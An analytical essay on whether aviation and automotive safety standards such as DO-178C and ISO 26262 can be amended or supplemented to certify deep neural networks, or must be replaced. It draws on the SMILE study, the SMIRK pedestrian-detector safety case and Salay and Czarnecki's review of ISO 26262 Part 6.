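# Do Safety Standards Need Replacing to Certify Deep Neural Networks?

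## What safety standards assume about software, and what a neural network changes

Safety certification is a formal finding by an authority or independent assessor that a product meets its safety requirements. Aircraft, cars and industrial machines all contain software whose failure could kill people, and the engineers who write it follow published safety standards. Those standards assume that people decide what the software does: they state the required behaviour, write code to produce it, and check that the code does so. A deep neural network (DNN) is a many-layered mathematical function whose numerical weights come from training on data rather than being chosen by a programmer. Manufacturers want DNNs because they are very good at tasks such as finding a pedestrian or a runway in a camera image. Engineers disagree about whether the existing standards can be extended to cover them.

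### Law, standard and means of compliance

Aviation has the clearest arrangement, and the law itself is short. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *AC 25.1309-1B* that a failure that would cause multiple deaths must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European rules as a similar requirement that a system should do its job safely in all foreseeable conditions. Neither rule specifies how to write or test code.

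Two industry associations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) points out that such documents have no legal force of their own. They gain weight when a regulator recognises them as a means of compliance, a method that it accepts as showing that a product meets the law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects, but a company may also propose another method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires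 that the alternative give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA approve it product by product.

Vidot and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, expect no change to the European regulation as long as a network finishes learning before it is installed. They think the standards give too little guidance on how to show compliance. So the argument in aviation is mostly about standards rather than the law.

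The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, including those in industrial machinery. Independent assessors, often private firms, judge products against it. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, according to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers. Carmakers follow ISO 26262 voluntarily.

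Who checks a car depends on where it is sold. In the European Union, authorities must approve a vehicle before it goes on the market, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The United States requires no such approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues federal vehicle safety standards but does not certify vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025). The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, must use "reasonable care" in doing so, and faces civil penalties if it breaks the rules. A car can therefore go on sale in the United States without any outside body having examined how its software was developed.

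### From hazard to test

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. The left side goes down from hazards to requirements to design, the code is at the bottom, and the right side goes up through tests, each of which checks the item at the same height on the left.

Electric power steering is a good example of a conventional system. A sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel, and a motor adds force. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues applied the opening phase of ISO 26262 to a generic system of this kind for the US Department of Transportation. They worked out how each function might go wrong. For instance, the sensor could measure the driver's effort in the opposite direction, and the car might then move sideways unintentionally. The analysts must set a safety goal for every hazard, and for this one the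 goal would be to prevent unintended sideways motion.

The rest of the V might go as follows, with invented details. An engineer writes a requirement to compare two torque sensors every few milliseconds and, if they disagree about direction, to fade out the motor and warn the driver. The motor must fade out gradually because a sudden, unannounced loss of assistance is another hazard on the team's list. A programmer turns the requirement into a dozen lines of code. A tester feeds the code contradictory readings and checks that the motor command falls at the right rate. The team then runs tests on a bench with real sensors, and finally in a car on a track, where they check again whether the vehicle ever swerves by itself.

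This is a lot of work even for a familiar function. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018) derives four safety goals and 125 safety requirements in 454 pages, and covers only the concept phase.

Traceability connects the stages of the V by documenting the links from each hazard and requirement to the design, code and tests that address it. DO-178C requires these links to run in both directions, so that every requirement is implemented and all code traces back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. For the most critical aircraft software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the steering motor fades out only when the sensors disagree and the car is moving, testers have to vary each of those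 conditions separately. Code that no test reaches indicates that a test is missing or that no requirement calls for the code.

### Assurance levels

The rigour a standard requires depends on how bad a failure would be. In aviation the scale runs from DAL A, the strictest, to DAL E. In an illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, a wrong reading of the aircraft's pitch angle is catastrophic, so that function is level A. A camera system's failure to detect the runway is only "major", so that function is level C. Their runway detector does not operate the controls, and conventional software monitors its output.

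Severity also determines how often a failure may occur. As a guideline, the FAA accepts catastrophic failures no more than about once per billion flight hours, and major ones no more than about once per hundred thousand. Engineers can estimate how often hardware wears out, but a software bug is present from the start, so for software the level determines how carefully people must work. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned, systematic actions that justify confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

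ISO 26262 uses ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. Analysts score each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (whether the driver could prevent that harm). At motorway speed, the swerve in the earlier example could kill someone, people drive on motorways every day, and few drivers would correct it in time. It therefore gets the top score on all three, which makes it ASIL D. Lowering any one score by a step would make it ASIL C. IEC 61508 uses SIL 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

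### Building a pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants a camera system that finds pedestrians. Its engineers first state the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as city streets by day and night, in rain but not snow. They collect images from that domain, discard the faulty ones, and have people draw a box around every pedestrian. Then they split the labelled images into a training set, a validation set and a test set.

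The network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer computes

h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W and b are its weights, and f is a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Pixels go in at the bottom, and boxes with confidence scores come out at the top. The weights start out random, so the first boxes are nonsense. A training program compares them with the human-drawn boxes, computes a single number for the size of the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes this number smaller. It does this over and over. The engineers use the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. Finally they freeze the weights and run the test images, which the developers should never have seen. The result is an estimate of generalisation, meaning how well the network performs on inputs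 that it was not trained on.

Theory can say something about generalisation too. Vidot and colleagues give the general form of the guarantee:

Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the true error over all possible inputs, r̂ is the error on the training sample, and δ is the accepted probability that r falls outside the margin ε around r̂. The margin typically shrinks as the sample grows and widens as the model becomes more complex. The bound applies only to the average error on inputs of the same kind as the sample. Engineers cannot use it to identify which pedestrian the network will miss, and it no longer applies if the real streets differ from those in the images.

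### Four assumptions under strain

A neural network with frozen weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. Durand and colleagues confine their proposals to such networks, so the common complaint that neural networks are unpredictable does not apply here. These networks are difficult to certify for other reasons.

The standards assume that written requirements are complete, but nobody has written a full definition of what a pedestrian looks like, including people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden by a van. Vidot and colleagues say the same of runways, and describe developers as using millions of images in the hope that the data will complete the specification. Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics*, are less concerned. They count requirements among the objectives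 that a vision system can meet, presumably because a short statement of the function is easy enough to write. But they face the same problem when they ask how anyone would show that a dataset samples the real world finely enough.

Traceability is a bigger problem, because a DNN often has millions of weights and no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Boniol and colleagues note that if one network detected both runways and other aircraft, it would be hard to tell which part did which.

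Third, safety standards assume a human-readable design, which a neural network lacks. A reviewer can follow the steering code line by line, but can't read a file of numerical weights that way. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Vidot and colleagues think regulators may want explanations of a network's outputs where the function is critical enough. Durand and colleagues consider such explanations unnecessary for certification and would judge the network on measured performance, much as engineers qualify a piece of hardware.

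Test coverage is also less informative for a neural network. The code that runs a network consists largely of the same multiplications and additions repeated, so one photograph can exercise nearly all of it. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the tests included a case such as a child at dusk. Running a large number of tests is a poor substitute. In an example from Boniol and colleagues, the scene-recognition part of an aircraft's taxiing system is allowed less than one undetected wrong output per 10,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent hours without such an error.

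Boniol and colleagues also describe failures that do not fit well into the usual categories of hardware faults and software bugs. An overexposed image can cause a detector to fail even when every component works and the code has no bugs. They conclude that the current standard for aircraft software cannot apply to vision-based perception. Later reviews have examined more closely where ISO 26262 and the aviation standards fall short.

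### Four responses, and an ambiguous phrase

If a standard does not fit, its owners and the regulators have four options. In the table, "ML component" means the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the data processing around it.

| Response | What happens to the existing standard | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Its owner withdraws it for software that contains a DNN | ISO publishes a new standard for the whole pedestrian-braking system, hand-written brake code included |
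| Amendment | Its owner changes some clauses | ISO adds a measure of dataset coverage to the testing clauses of ISO 26262 |
| Supplement | It stays in force around the ML component | A new document governs the detector's images and training, and ISO 26262 still governs the brake code |
| Case-by-case approval | It stays as it is | A regulator and one aircraft maker agree on what evidence will do for one runway detector |

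A call for a "new standard" could mean a replacement or a supplement, and much of the dispute over DNNs depends on which is meant. In aviation, DO-178C arrived in 2011 with separate documents on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software). Each has its own number and title and can add or modify objectives, but the FAA does not let anyone use them on their own. Object-oriented code therefore needed a new standard only in the sense of a supplement to DO-178C.

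Writers on machine learning are often no clearer about whether to replace the standards or supplement them. Tambon and colleagues say that learning from data makes most of the earlier standards inapplicable, and report that researchers are working on new ones. Durand and colleagues also want additional standards, but in effect they would supplement the existing ones. They keep aviation's hazard analysis, give the ML component an ordinary assurance level, and leave the software around it under the traditional rules. Vidot and colleagues leave open whether to adapt the current approach or build another.

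Overarching Properties, a framework from a group that included the FAA, EASA and NASA, is the proposal that comes closest to replacing the existing standards. An applicant would have to show that the intended behaviour is correct and complete, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. Traceability and coverage would no longer be compulsory. Boniol and colleagues favour the framework for computer vision. Tambon and colleagues objected in 2021 that it has no clear checklist, which makes it harder to enforce, and they saw no sign of wide adoption.

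The four strained assumptions do not settle the choice between these options. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, which is a good reason to write rules for weights but not to stop tracing hand-written brake code. Advocates of replacement would have to show that a DNN also undermines the rest of the standard, such as the hazard analysis or the assignment of assurance levels, so badly that a supplement or an amendment could not repair it.

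## The Swedish study that called for new standards, and the pedestrian detector its authors then built

The clearest argument for writing new standards comes from a Swedish study, *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), which concluded that the car standard ISO 26262 does not fit DNNs and that updating it would probably not be enough. A 2018 preprint contains the same argument. The study was part of SMILE, a project involving the research institute RISE, Volvo Cars, the truck maker AB Volvo and two engineering firms. The lead author, Markus Borg, and a mostly new team later built a pedestrian detector and wrote a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their experience helps check the earlier conclusion.

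### One claim about standards, another about science

Borg and colleagues write that the gap between machine learning and ISO 26262 "probably needs to be bridged by new standards rather than incremental updates", and they do not believe in quick fixes to the existing text. In the table of findings near the end of the paper, they drop the "probably" and state that the gap requires new standards, so anyone who reads only the table will see a firmer claim than the one they argue for.

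A few paragraphs later, they report that companies do not know how to approach a certification agency with a DNN, and they claim that the gap "appears not to be bridgeable in the foreseeable future through incremental science alone".

The claim about science does little to support the claim about standards. Borg and colleagues themselves say that a safety standard records the best practice available when people write it, which is why standards lag behind research. If nobody yet knows how to verify a DNN, a committee drafting a new standard will have as little to work with as one revising the old standard, which is a reason to expect a long wait for either. Borg and colleagues also say, in the same sentence as the remark about science, that safety standards will most likely need to "largely adapt", which sounds more like amendment than replacement.

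They don't say whether a new standard would replace ISO 26262 or supplement it for the ML component, and their wording fits both readings equally well. The one forthcoming document they name, ISO 21448, was to become a companion to ISO 26262, and they had not yet seen its contents.

### What the workshops could not answer

The complaint about ISO 26262 itself is specific. Its software part requires source-code inspection and structural coverage, and Borg and colleagues think neither works on a DNN. Their workshops with industry engineers also produced a list of questions that the standard left open:

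- Is a DNN a single software unit, or a component? The answer affects which of the standard's requirements apply to it.
- Can engineers treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure? If so, do the standard's numerical targets for hardware failures apply?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a DNN, and how much coverage is enough?
- Which measures of accuracy should engineers use, and should the requirements contain targets that the team later has to verify?

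These are real problems for anyone trying to comply. A carmaker that treats misclassification as a hardware failure would aim for a target failure rate, whereas one that treats it as a software bug would be expected to find and remove it. But a committee could settle each one by adding a definition or a clause to ISO 26262. None of the four is a reason to abandon the standard's hazard analysis or its assurance levels.

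### The evidence behind the claims

The study had three main sources. The first was a series of six workshops, held about once a month, where engineers discussed a camera that detects animals on the road. Much of the discussion was about robustness. The term has a formal definition, but participants tended to translate it as "something you can trust". They wanted a detector that didn't miss animals or cause needless braking, even at dusk or in sun glare.

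The researchers also reviewed the literature, starting from 14 papers and following citations backwards and forwards until they had 64. Of these, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and were mostly about neural networks in flight controllers, while 25 dated from 2013 to 2016 and were mostly about cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers could learn from what aerospace engineers had done a decade earlier.

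Finally, they ran an online survey in July and August 2017. Forty-nine practitioners responded, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. None called themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it. Twenty-nine agreed that their employer saw verifying features based on machine learning as particularly difficult, and only 10 thought their employer was well prepared for it.

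This is decent evidence that many safety engineers felt unprepared in 2017, but much weaker evidence about what to do with the standards, because the published survey questions do not cover that. Respondents rated seven challenges, such as robustness and transparency, and five kinds of solution, none of which was a new or amended standard. The closest was "process guidelines", meaning advice on matters such as collecting training data, which ranked second from last. Simulated test cases ranked first. One respondent did comment that machine learning brings an "end of predictability" and requires a paradigm shift.

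Borg and colleagues describe their sample as a convenience sample, recruited by inviting people in their extended network and advertising in LinkedIn groups. The percentages therefore cannot be taken to represent the whole industry, and people who answer such an advertisement may well be more interested in machine learning than their colleagues. Borg and colleagues also say they will discuss threats to validity, but the published paper does not include that discussion.

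As evidence of the gap, Borg and colleagues also cite *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2018), which recommended ways to adapt the standard rather than replace it. One can agree that the gap exists and still reject adaptation, but Borg and colleagues give little reason for doing so beyond their general view that DNNs are a paradigm shift.

Two of them were also working on how to adapt the existing standard, ISO 26262. On 28 May 2018, the day the journal received the SMILE manuscript, a workshop in Gothenburg featured a short paper on the subject, *Automotive safety and machine learning*, by Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018). They proposed three changes. The standard should place requirements on the network's design and training process, because trying to understand the connections in a finished network yields little. Testers should check that a slight change to the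 input does not change the output sharply. And teams should design their tests more thoroughly, with methods for detecting when the model is uncertain or outside the conditions of its training.

All three could become clauses in the existing standard. The evidence for them is thin too, consisting of written answers and interviews with two experts, one lasting 48 minutes and the other 30. Henriksson and colleagues also don't say how much sensitivity is too much, which a carmaker would need to know. Still, given this paper, it is hard to read the SMILE study as the conclusion of people who had tried amending the existing standard and found that it didn't work.

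### Putting the network in a cage

The workshop engineers were keen on safety cages, separate monitors that detect unsafe or unfamiliar conditions and hand control to a simpler, conventional function. In the version Borg and colleagues had in mind, the monitor would compare each input with the training data. If the input looked too different, the system would switch to a "safe track" that contained no machine learning and that engineers could develop in the traditional way.

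The idea is attractive because ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition. Engineers can split a strict safety requirement between redundant parts of a system, so that each part can have a lower assurance level than the whole. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains that the parts must be independent and diverse. Otherwise a single fault could disable them all.

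Borg and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Heckemann and others to use a safety cage in this way. The complicated function would be labelled QM, for "quality management", meaning that ordinary quality control is enough. The much simpler monitor would carry the higher ASIL.

Take an invented example, a motorway cruise control in which a DNN chooses the car's speed from camera images. One hazard is that the car drives into a stationary queue, and suppose that the analysts rate this ASIL D. The engineers add a monitor with its own radar, which continually computes the distance the car needs to stop:

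d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the rate at which the car can slow down. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, d is 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If the radar finds a stationary object closer than that, the monitor overrides the DNN and brakes.

The monitor is a few lines of readable code. A programmer can trace each line to a requirement and a tester can cover every branch, so ISO 26262 applies to it as intended. Nobody needs to inspect the DNN's weights, because the argument that the car will stop does not rely on them. The engineers must still show that the monitor and the DNN are independent. If they shared a camera, mud on the lens could block the view of both.

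A design like this needs no new standard. If safety cages worked for every use of a DNN in a car, most of the case for new standards would disappear, so it is a little odd that the same paper recommends both safety cages and new standards.

But cruise control is an easy case because a short formula describes the danger, and no such formula exists for recognising a pedestrian. A radar-based monitor that braked for every object on the road would also brake for empty boxes, and sudden braking can kill people in the car behind. Borg and colleagues were confident that DNN technology was ready to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and they tested this in the later project.

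### SMIRK, a pedestrian detector in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the system's code and data, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf DNN with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights that the team trained to draw boxes around pedestrians. If it finds one, the safety cage checks the result with a second neural network, which tests whether the image is unfamiliar, and hand-written rules that reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in the air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

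The second network is an autoencoder. It compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training makes it good at rebuilding images like those in the training data, and it tends to do worse on anything else. The error is therefore a measure of unfamiliarity:

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a value in the original image, x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value, and n is the number of values. SMIRK rejects the detection if e is above 0.004. Once it has rejected an object, it goes on rejecting it whatever the later images contain.

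The team first fed the autoencoder whole images, but the background obscured the differences between a pedestrian and, say, a cone. They switched to the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. Results at close range were still so unreliable that the team turned the autoencoder off for objects within 10 metres.

The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes with no pedestrian in its way. In its hazard analysis, the team judged this harder to control than a missed pedestrian. A driver who sees a pedestrian can brake, but has no chance to counteract a car that suddenly brakes by itself. When the cage rejects a detection, SMIRK therefore does nothing and leaves the braking to the driver.

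### Building the safety case

The team used AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for safety arguments and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. It is guidance rather than a standard. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS applies to models trained on labelled data before deployment.

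AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. The team defines what the ML component is responsible for, sets its safety requirements, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it on fresh data, and tests it inside the complete system. The process requires 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence.

SMIRK's top requirement is that the car must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. From this the team derived a requirement that the ML component identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away. They then set numerical targets for it, such as finding at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. They also specified what the data must contain, for example images of pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. A table records which data requirements serve which safety requirements, and the final tests check whether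 the component meets the targets.

This is recognisably the traceability that conventional standards demand, except that it leads to data and tests instead of lines of code, and nobody had to explain what any particular weight was for.

All the images came from the simulator. The team scripted 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The scenarios used eight human figures: three for development, two for the developers' own tests, and three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final verification. Engineers from a different company, who had no part in developing the model, ran that verification.

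### Test results

The table gives the main verification results for the detector by itself and with the autoencoder switched on.

| Measure | Limit used in the tests | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
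| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. With the autoencoder it met all four limits, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK satisfied its requirements. The last row is doubtful, however, because their written specification requires 99% of sequences to have no more than one miss, which would make the limit 1% instead of 3%. SMIRK with its autoencoder meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

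Within 80 metres, the autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. That is about nine more images with a missed pedestrian for every false detection removed. All of the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car.

Adult men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, and the only adult man in the verification images was the construction worker. The training images had no construction workers, so the autoencoder presumably treated his clothes as unfamiliar. It had done much better in the developers' own tests, wrongly rejecting only 21 pedestrian images in all. The figures in those tests, a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual, were also new to it.

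Tests of the whole system went better. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. SMIRK recognised both pedestrians, but too late for the car to stop. It never braked for the simple shapes in another 13 scenarios, and small random changes to the scenarios did not affect whether SMIRK passed.

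These results come from very easy conditions. SMIRK's operational design domain is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Hardly anything in the background changes except the clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the value of their non-pedestrian examples, since nothing appears in the simulator unless someone scripts it. The cage's rejection of a pyramid is little evidence that it would reject a deer or a billboard with a person on it.

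The safety case is also some way from certification. It does not assign SMIRK an ASIL, and its only outside reviewers were the paper's peer reviewers, not a certification body. The companies in the project were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The safety case was large even for this toy domain, which suggests that a real one would take a lot of work.

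### Does SMIRK weaken the case for new standards?

SMIRK, the pedestrian detector, weakens the case for replacing safety standards. The team began with a hazard analysis of the kind ISO 26262 requires and tested the hand-written code with conventional unit tests. They added a draft of ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but perceives its surroundings poorly, and AMLAS, for the ML component. These supplemented ISO 26262 rather than replacing it. Borg and colleagues now describe the new initiatives as complementing the conventional standards. If that is what Borg meant by "new standards" in 2018, SMIRK is evidence for his view. If he meant that ISO 26262 had to be replaced, his team later built SMIRK without doing so, at least in a simulator.

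A defender of the stronger view can fairly reply that the safety cage did not fulfil the role the SMILE study proposed for it. ASIL decomposition works when the monitor is simple enough to meet the strict requirement. SMIRK's monitor is itself a DNN, so code inspection and structural coverage reveal as little about it as they do about the detector. The construction worker case shows that it can fail to generalise in the same way. A monitor that has to recognise unfamiliar images may therefore need the same kind of assurance as the network it checks.

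The two networks are also not independent. They use the same camera and were trained on the same images, and the autoencoder examines only the box that the detector has drawn, so it cannot catch a pedestrian the detector misses. The team does not claim to have used ASIL decomposition, and it is hard to see how they could have. Their fallback also relies on an attentive driver, so it would not help in a driverless car.

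I think this reply refutes the idea that carmakers could put a safety cage around any DNN and leave ISO 26262 unchanged. But it does not show that they need to replace the standard, because rules that cover one trained network can also cover two. The SMIRK safety case already treats the detector and the autoencoder as parts of one ML component, with shared requirements and tests.

Those rules would have to add a way to decide what level of performance is good enough. SMIRK's target of finding 93% of pedestrians came from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked that it was workable in their simulator. They did not derive it from an ASIL or from an acceptable rate of accidents. An assessor could not tell from the safety case whether 93% is enough for a real car.

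## Checking the car software standard technique by technique

The SMILE study rejected incremental updates to ISO 26262 without going through its software requirements one at a time. Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had already gone through them in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared in print in April 2018. That paper and a longer follow-up make the most detailed case for amending the standard.

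They concentrated on Part 6 of the standard, which covers software development and lists 75 techniques. Of these, 34 concern the unit level, where programmers write and test individual components, and the rest concern the architecture that joins the components. How strongly the standard recommends a technique depends on the ASIL. For example, it makes no recommendation at ASIL A or B about running independent versions of a function in parallel, but it recommends the technique at C and highly recommends it at D.

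### Which techniques still work

Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three grades. Some apply to a neural network unchanged. For example, testers can try inputs at the edges of the permitted range without knowing how the component works inside. They can also inject faults by breaking connections or changing weights at random.

Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues go through the code step by step, which nobody can usefully do with a file of weights. The remaining techniques have no counterpart for neural networks. One rule forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, but a trained network has no variable names.

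About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply, regardless of how strongly the standard recommends them. The highly recommended techniques that do apply are mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 techniques. Henriksson and colleagues say that seven of these need adaptation, including code inspection, static code analysis and two measures of structural coverage.

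In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed every requirement in Part 6, which makes it easier to see where the losses are. The table summarizes their comments on the unit level.

| Unit-level techniques | Number | How well they suit a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Design notations | 4 | Developers already use all four |
| Design and coding principles | 10 | Poorly, because they assume conventional code |
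| Verification of design and code | 8 | Manual reviews need a readable model, and several automated methods are at an early stage |
| Kinds of unit test | 5 | Four apply at least partly |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | All apply if there is a partial specification |
| Coverage measures | 3 | They need substitutes |

The 40% figure is a poor measure of how much safety is lost, because it counts every technique equally. It amounts to 13 or 14 of the 34 techniques, and the ten design and coding principles, which include rules against recursion and unconditional jumps, probably account for most of those. Losing these principles does little harm, since a file of weights contains no jumps and the principles still apply to the conventional code that runs the network. Inspection counts as only one technique, but it is one of the main ways for a second person to catch a mistake.

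The grades also depend on judgement. The first paper classed back-to-back testing, which compares a design model with the code made from it, as adaptable, but the follow-up classed it as not applicable.

### Rules that state their purpose

Salay and colleagues propose that each requirement state its intent and how mature a technique must be, instead of naming the technique. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so the revised clause would require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. A C programmer could keep following the old rule, while a team training a network would choose a different technique. The change would also help people who use functional or logic programming languages, which are hard to accept under the present wording.

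The word "accepted" is difficult to apply because most good practices in machine learning have yet to achieve consensus, as Salay and Czarnecki concede. They also describe the lack of agreed design principles as a gap. A simple tool can find repeated variable names, but under the new clause an assessor would have to decide whether, say, a heat map of the pixels behind each detection makes a network clear enough, and another assessor might disagree. A committee could reduce the problem by publishing a list of accepted techniques and revising it often.

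Some of the proposed amendments don't concern code. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues would widen this definition, since a driver who trusts automated steering too much may stop watching the road even though nothing has malfunctioned. They would leave the analysis of failures mostly unchanged because a network's unusual faults, such as a bad training set, all lead to a wrong output for some input, as most ordinary software faults do.

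### Redrafting Part 6

Salay and Czarnecki turned these ideas into draft clauses for supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples. They amended three requirements and wrote twelve new ones.

One new clause would allow machine learning only where a conventional program is inadequate. The clause would permit it for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which nobody can specify completely, but not for "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which engineers can specify precisely and program using radar or lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Other clauses would make developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, check their data against written requirements, and find out why each test passed or failed, since a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

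They also calculated how far the standard's methods depend on having a specification and a readable implementation. For each ASIL, a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over the methods m. C(m) is 1 if a method still works and 0 otherwise, and R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. With two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, losing a highly recommended one would leave a score of 3/5, or 0.6. The table gives the scores averaged over the four ASILs.

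| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination. But any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so the scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. This result is much less encouraging than the 40%, and it explains why they think the approach of ISO 26262 can work for machine learning only if someone deals with both obstacles.

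Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), at the German research institute fortiss, had proposed different extensions in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*. They would link individual neurons to recognisable features, check the training data as part of the specification, and replace coverage testing with formal analysis, meaning mathematical proofs about what the network can output.

Researchers trained networks of several sizes on the same data to suggest motorway manoeuvres, then checked how fast each might suggest moving left when another vehicle was already there. The highest speed was about 0.5 metres per second for one network and 2.1 for another, and not all of the networks met the safety requirement. Checking the data is therefore not enough by itself.

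Proposals to amend ISO 26262 continued after ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on AI in cars. Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, outlines a version of ISO 26262 with extra life-cycle phases for machine learning.

### Full coverage of a faulty network

The problem with structural coverage is easiest to see in a small example. Take an invented network that decides whether to brake. Its inputs are x₁, how upright an object is, and x₂, how strongly it stands out from the background, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The program has three lines:

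h = max(0, Wx + b)

y = v·h + c

brake = (y > 0)

Suppose that training sets the rows of W to (2, 1) and (−2, 1), b to (−2, 0), v to (1, −1) and c to −0.5. For a pedestrian in daylight, x is (1, 1). The first neuron computes 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The second computes −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, which the max function turns into 0. So y is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the car brakes.

| Object | x | h | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
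| Pedestrian in daylight | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | Brakes, correctly |
| White road marking | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1.5 | Does not brake, correctly |
| Pedestrian at dusk | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 0) | −0.3 | Does not brake, wrongly |

The daylight test alone runs every line of the program, and there are no branches to test because the program has no "if" statement. The coverage report shows 100%, but the car still hits the pedestrian at dusk. If retraining changed c to −1.5, the car would also ignore the pedestrian in daylight, and coverage would still be 100%.

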